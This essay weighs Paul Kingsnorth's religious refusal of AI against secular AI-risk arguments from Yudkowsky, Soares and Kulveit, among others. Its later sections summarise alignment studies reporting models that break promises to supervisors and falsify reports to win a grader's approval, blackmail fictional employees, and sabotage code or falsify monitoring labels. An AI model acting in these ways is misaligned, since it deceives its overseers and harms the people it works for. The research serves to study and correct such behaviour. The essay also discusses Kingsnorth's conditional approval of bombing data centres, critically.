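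Kingsnorth thinks people are storytelling animals, so he might have been expected to notice the word "stories". The two men still disagree about what the question means. Amodei explains how people could stay content after machines overtake them, while Kingsnorth is asking what people are for. Given his belief in a sacred order, contentment probably wouldn't satisfy him as an answer. Amodei says hunter-gatherers might have imagined that our well-fed society had no purpose, because it lacks hunting and its rituals. He takes this as a reason to expect new purposes to appear, but Kingsnorth's history of the four Ps suggests that the hunter-gatherers would have been at least partly right.

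Kingsnorth is more convincing when he says that Amodei is telling the story of Progress. The best evidence is a passage Kingsnorth doesn't quote, in which Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from "the instant humanity invented the transistor", or even from the control of fire. In 2021, Kingsnorth had listed the belief that new technology is inevitable among the Machine's values.

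Amodei also hopes that people can use AI to anticipate the problems it brings. In Cherwell's *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth*, Kingsnorth calls this pattern a "progress trap", an idea he takes from the historian Ronald Wright, in which each technology causes problems that only more technology can solve. Artificial fertilisers and pesticides fed a larger population after the war but damaged the soil and killed insects, and by then the population was too large for farmers to go back. He calls AI a perfect example and says nobody seems to know what problem it is supposed to solve. Amodei does list such problems at length, starting with disease. The trap is still a good reason to ask whether people could turn back if AI's cures caused problems of their own.

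### Technological ascesis

Kingsnorth proposes "technological ascesis" as an alternative to making AI safer. Ascesis is the Greek word for the self-discipline or self-denial of Christian monks and hermits, and he applies it to machines in two degrees.

The milder degree is to choose limits and keep to them. In 2023 Kingsnorth's own limits ruled out smartphones, QR codes, digital health passports and state-run digital currency. He used a basic phone, turned off his computer at weekends and avoided sat navs, smart meters and voice assistants. He told Cherwell that he doesn't use social media either. The stricter degree is to smash the smartphone, sell the laptop, leave the internet for good and build a community with others who have done the same. In the book he calls people who take this path "raw" ascetics. According to the Crisis Magazine review, the word comes from the political scientist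 James C. Scott, who wrote about "raw" and "cooked" barbarians in the Asian hills who escaped central government.

Kingsnorth practises the milder degree, although he argues that it isn't enough if users really are building their own replacement. He admits that his arrangement is imperfect and says he is testing what is possible, not trying to live a pure life. He is stricter about AI. He told Sayers in September 2025, "I'm not going to ever use an AI", and in February 2026 he promised not to engage with it "consciously" in his work. He needs that qualifier because search engines and email programs now include AI whether users want it or not.

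The campaign turns this into three pledges for writers: not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators, editors and others whose work is entirely human-made. Anyone who agrees has joined. In *‘Against AI’*, Kingsnorth offers free logos by the Colorado craftsman Justin Clark, one set for writers and another for readers. He has no funding and doesn't intend to run anything.

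The second pledge will be hard to keep because, if AI novels become as convincing as Kingsnorth expects, supporters will have to trust writers who say they didn't use AI. In *The Prompt is Not the Craft*, Klein gives a reason why a writer's word might still matter. He signs his essays to show that a person intended every sentence, and he thinks a chatbot's sentences mean nothing because nobody means anything by them.

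Klein, who edits the American woodworking magazine Mortise & Tenon, is the clearest evidence that anyone has taken up the campaign. He built the campaign's website and prints its logo in all his publications. But his magazine had long prohibited its authors from using generative AI, so the campaign gave him a logo for a rule he already had. The same is true of two cases that readers mentioned under Kingsnorth's essay, a craft author who had asked Search Press to print a no-AI statement and a military science-fiction publisher that was already labelling its books. Since nobody has to register, Kingsnorth has no count of supporters. The Express Tribune's *Thousands of authors release a blank book accusing AI of stealing* (2026) reports that about 10,000 authors put their names to an empty book in March 2026. They were protesting against AI companies using their work without permission, and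 a writer can object to that while still using AI.

### Whether to smash it

In the book, Kingsnorth describes bombing data centres as the mindset of the raw ascetic. When Sayers suggested that he was "not not calling for it", he replied that bombing them would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but that someone would build more unless people changed their way of seeing. He said he still more or less believes in non-violent direct action, and that destroying a technology that will destroy life is justifiable "if you're not harming people". He didn't know how anyone could apply that principle to a global network that has no central computer. On whether people should bomb data centres or read Iain McGilchrist, he said, "Probably both, but I don't know."

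In The Metropolitan Review's *Against Doom*, Emma Collins calls the passage in the book the fantasy of a fundamentalist mind. Kingsnorth's hedges make his position milder than that, and his own condition would rule out bombing most data centres, since people work in them. But he conditionally called such bombing a good idea, so Collins has some reason to be alarmed.

### Objections to refusal

The easiest objection to Kingsnorth is that he sells his case against the internet on the internet. He told Cherwell that he would have no career without writing online, and that living without a connection has become almost impossible in the last twenty or thirty years. This is a fair reply, and it gives him a reason to refuse AI early, because a technology is easier to refuse before banks and bus companies depend on it. He writes in *Writers Against AI* that "Nobody can make us use these things -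 not yet".

A harder objection is that his refusal leaves the system unchanged. Collins points out that he spends much of the book attacking individualism and then tells each reader to put his own house in order. Elizabeth Wainwright, reviewing the book for Resurgence, found the way out its thinnest part, and Repp thinks its more serious flaw is that it offers no clear alternative to the Machine. In Weiss's *How We Lost Ourselves to Technology*, Kingsnorth answers that there is "no five-point plan to save the world" and no manifesto for everybody. He would rather people change how they see and then rebuild small communities. *Opposing the machine* (The Ecological Citizen, April 2026) sides with him on the grounds that grand solutions from above tend to repeat the desire for control that caused the trouble.

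Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, doubts that small communities would survive. "Isolation is no refuge from the Machine", he writes, and he gives Japan and Tibet as examples. Japan industrialised after American warships arrived in 1853, and it sank a Russian fleet in 1905. Tibet stood apart, and China overran it in 1950. Amodei makes much the same point about countries that give up AI. Kingsnorth has a case for personal refusal, but he has no answer to the threat from a hostile neighbour that uses AI.

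Gray, a philosopher who admires much of the book, also thinks Kingsnorth looks forward to a breakdown that would bring barbarism. About ten million people died in the Russian civil war, eight million of them from famine and disease, and the result was a dictatorship that industrialised by force. Eight billion people now depend on mechanised farming, shipping and refrigeration, and if these failed, Gray expects hungry city dwellers to plunder the smallholdings. Kingsnorth had told Sayers a few weeks earlier that "everything's falling down" and that this gives people the freedom to start again. He was talking more about culture than food supplies, which doesn't answer Gray's point. But Gray's argument applies far more to mechanised farming than to AI, which people can refuse now without anyone starving.

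Several critics think Kingsnorth undervalues what modernity has given people. Collins, in The Metropolitan Review, mentions the religious freedom that converts like Kingsnorth rely on. The Ecological Citizen's reviewer asks whether he also condemns antibiotics and anaesthesia, and if so when he plans to give them up. Kingsnorth conceded to Sayers that modernity "creates lots of things that we find good and useful, obviously", and asked what people give up in exchange. He hasn't answered that question for medicine, where AI makes it most pressing. Amodei expects powerful AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten. The three pledges cover writing and related arts, so they don't help a parent decide whether to accept an AI-designed drug that their child needs.

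## How his case differs from secular arguments about AI risk

Some of the people who most want to stop superhuman AI share none of Kingsnorth's religion and little of his dislike of technology. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with today's methods.

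Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI models. Engineers start with billions of numbers and let a program adjust them until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals in code. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to tell what goals the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate enough to have children, and it produced people who love sweetness and later invented calorie-free sweeteners. A model that scores well in training could likewise end up pursuing something only loosely related to what its makers meant, and they might not find out until it was powerful enough to get it. It would seek energy and materials that people also need, so it could harm them without hating them.

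The last step is the easiest to dispute, because an AI's goal can differ only slightly from the intended one, and companies have so far been able to find faults in their models and retrain them. Yudkowsky answered in a 2023 essay for TIME that nobody gets a second attempt at a superintelligence, because the first failure would kill everyone. He thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years.

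He also wrote there that the danger doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, so his argument doesn't require Kingsnorth's idea of a body waiting for a mind. He thought that care for people "could in principle be imbued into an AI", although nobody yet knew how. He objects to building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do it safely. He and Soares suggest using biotechnology to make people clever enough to solve the problem, but Kingsnorth would presumably see that as part of the Machine too.

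### Kingsnorth's version of Yudkowsky

Kingsnorth has cited Yudkowsky since 2023, but loosely. In "The Neon God", he used Yudkowsky's essay as a radical example of how frightened "the people actually running the show" are, although Yudkowsky runs no AI company. In 2025 he told Sayers that Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres of any country where someone is developing AI, and to destroy its electricity network. He called Yudkowsky "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski", after the American who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against technology.

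In TIME, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a falling limit on computing power and a system for tracking the specialised chips. He proposed an airstrike only if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of those chips, and the target was "a rogue datacenter". He didn't mention electricity networks. The comparison with Kaczynski also ignores Yudkowsky's distinction, in a note the next day, between lawful force, which backs every treaty, and unlawful violence. The book comes closer to the original. Cocker reports that it presents Yudkowsky as wanting the whole field shut down, not just a moratorium.

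Yudkowsky's original is more alarming than the paraphrase in one respect, because he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later explained that he meant the risk that another country would retaliate, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The secular argument closest to Kingsnorth's is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever plots against them.

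They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and shop, but mostly because these systems can't run without them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

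AI could remove that need. A firm that insisted on human staff would lose to one that didn't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that benefited could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, making further losses of human influence harder to prevent. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because machines use these resources more profitably.

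This is very like Kingsnorth's Machine, which keeps replacing human parts with technological ones, but it offers a better reason than any he gives for thinking that AI could be the last phase of the process and not just the latest. Kingsnorth follows Mumford in treating the pharaohs' labour gangs as an early version of the modern system. But a machine made of human parts depends on people who have to be fed and can stop working, as Egyptian tomb builders did under Ramesses III when their grain rations were late. A machine without human parts would not have this weakness.

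Kulveit and colleagues also have a secular explanation for Sydney, the chatbot that struck Kingsnorth as a being struggling to be born. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney's outbursts, and their accounts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

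*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because chip factories and power stations depend on paying customers and functioning governments, and a society losing both might not be able to keep improving its machines.

Kingsnorth would also object to how Kulveit and colleagues define alignment. They call a system aligned if it gives people what they want, whether or not it is just. They admit that culture shapes what people want, but they still think today's systems are fairly well aligned. Kingsnorth thinks the Machine taught people to want what it provides, so he gives their satisfaction little weight.

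### Would a well-aligned AI be a success?

His novel *Alexandria* shows how much he differs from people who work on alignment. In it, an AI named Wayland is compassionately uploading people into an immortal paradise. Kingsnorth describes this setting as a world where Amodei's hopes and fears have both come true.

An alignment researcher's objection to Wayland would depend on how it got people to leave their bodies. If it used force, this is a standard example of a badly chosen goal. Its makers asked it to end suffering but left out nearly everything else they cared about, and it found that suffering requires bodies. If Wayland instead persuaded people by working on their fears, most researchers would still call it a failure, because consent gained through manipulation doesn't count for much. Kingsnorth could agree with both judgments.

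But if Wayland had told people the truth, given them as long as they liked to decide, and left the refusers in the fens alone, many alignment researchers would have little to object to. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called their "coherent extrapolated volition". If well-informed people would want to leave their bodies, an AI that helped them would be acting as intended. A researcher might still object that an uploaded mind is only a copy, which would mean Wayland had killed the people it uploaded. But that objection is about whether uploading works, and someone who thought it did could consider the empty Earth a success.

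Kingsnorth believes that a body is part of what God made a human being to be, and that people can't make it unimportant by ceasing to want it. He would say that the failure happened long before Wayland, when people lost the places, prayers and past that had made life in a body worth keeping, and so learned to want what Wayland later offered.

Kingsnorth therefore has to condemn a choice that nearly everyone might knowingly make, and his main reason will persuade only people who share something like his faith. The refusers do have some secular support. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that they would have good reason not to plug in, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Nozick's argument helps explain why someone would stay in the fens, but it is weaker against a paradise where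 people could still really do things together.

### Training methods or a way of seeing

Yudkowsky and Soares locate the danger in how companies train AI, and researchers can test parts of that claim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did so with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In the kind of training they studied, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the model's higher-scoring behavior is reinforced. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval looks just like one that pursues the developers' aims.

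The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They took copies of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One version of each copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. Another version learned the reverse. Each model then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task.

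The copy from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. The figures for the early copy were 40 and 24 percent. The same pattern appeared when a model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator and, less consistently, in trivial coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention the grader, the models' preferences changed much less during training.

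This is good evidence that training can instil something other than what developers intend, and that more training can make the problem worse. But it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and pursuing a high score is very different from seeking to use everyone's atoms as raw material.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more encouraging results at Anthropic. They were trying to stop Claude from blackmailing fictional employees. One method was to train the model on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.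 In another comparison, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3 percent. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) adds that the advice-trained model also did better on a separate assessment, so its improvement was not limited to one test.

That is evidence, though not decisive, that developers can influence a model's goals. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model whose goal is to please its graders may also do well on alignment tests. And in July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs.

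None of these results bears on Kingsnorth's claim that the danger lies in how people see the world. He could point out that a grader turns good work into a number, which is what Ellul meant by technique, and that o3 learned to optimize for that number. This illustrates his claim well, but OpenAI could improve the grader without changing how anyone there sees a forest or a workforce. Even if Anthropic's method had removed every trace of bad behaviour, Kingsnorth would still ask why people wanted such a machine and what it was doing to them. Evidence on that would have to come from studying people over years as they come to rely on AI.

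### Can anyone stop it?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kingsnorth wrote a few weeks later that no moratorium had resulted, "and it never will", and after three and a half years there still hasn't been one.

Yudkowsky wasn't hopeful either. In a note added to his TIME essay, he wrote that he didn't expect his proposal to be adopted, although a coalition of nuclear countries could decide to enforce it if enough people woke up one day and didn't want to die. The Decoder reports that in 2025 he still told The New York Times that anything short of a global shutdown was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

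Kingsnorth's reason for the prediction matters more than the prediction. He told Sayers that data centres "always get built again" unless people change their way of seeing. Yudkowsky, in TIME, blames a collective action problem: researchers who fear a catastrophe keep working because they expect others to continue without them. On Yudkowsky's account, an enforceable agreement would let people stop without changing their way of seeing. Amodei gives much the same reason for continuing, and such an agreement would remove that reason whether or not he still believed in Progress.

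History gives Kingsnorth some support. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for destroying a data centre. He thinks the strike may have kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But Iraq responded to the strike with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Bombing alone didn't change what Iraq's government wanted, though defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and inspections eventually stopped the programme.

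Stopping the technology may also be the wrong aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which they expect to take decades. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. If they are right, people will have more time than Yudkowsky thinks and more choice than Kingsnorth thinks, because somebody at a hospital or a school still has to decide to use it. The London café Kingsnorth describes, where nobody could order lunch without a phone, made such a choice. He would reply that the Machine built most of these institutions and that they will choose it again. The work of Kulveit and colleagues gives that reply some support, because organisations that refuse AI may not survive in a competitive market.

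### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky has said the most about what he would accept. He wrote in TIME that he would have backed a six-month pause if anyone had had a plan for survival that needed only six months. A plan he could accept would probably require researchers to understand a model's inner workings well enough to know its aims before it became dangerous. Good behaviour in today's models wouldn't be enough, because he expects the decisive test to come only once, with a system much more capable than any yet studied. His position is consistent, but it means hardly any experiment on a weaker model could prove him wrong.

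Kulveit and colleagues' argument is easier to check than Kingsnorth's. If AI takes over most paid work while households keep their buying power and governments keep answering to voters, they will have overestimated how much people's influence depends on their labour. If labour's share of the economy falls far below 60 percent and ordinary people lose their say over laws and budgets, the theory will look right, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

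The five years that Kingsnorth proposed to Sayers end in September 2030. A crash by then would show that he had overestimated the technology, but he objected to the Machine long before chatbots and would have no reason to stop objecting. In 2023 Kingsnorth offered a more useful set of questions to ask of any technology, including whether it serves "Humanity or the Machine" and "Nature or the technium" (Kevin Kelly's word for technology as a self-organising system). Some AI could conceivably pass. A village might use it for years to sustain its farms and language, and end up with stronger ties to its land and its dead. By the test Kingsnorth borrowed from the Luddites, he ought to count that in AI's favour, but he has already promised never to use it.
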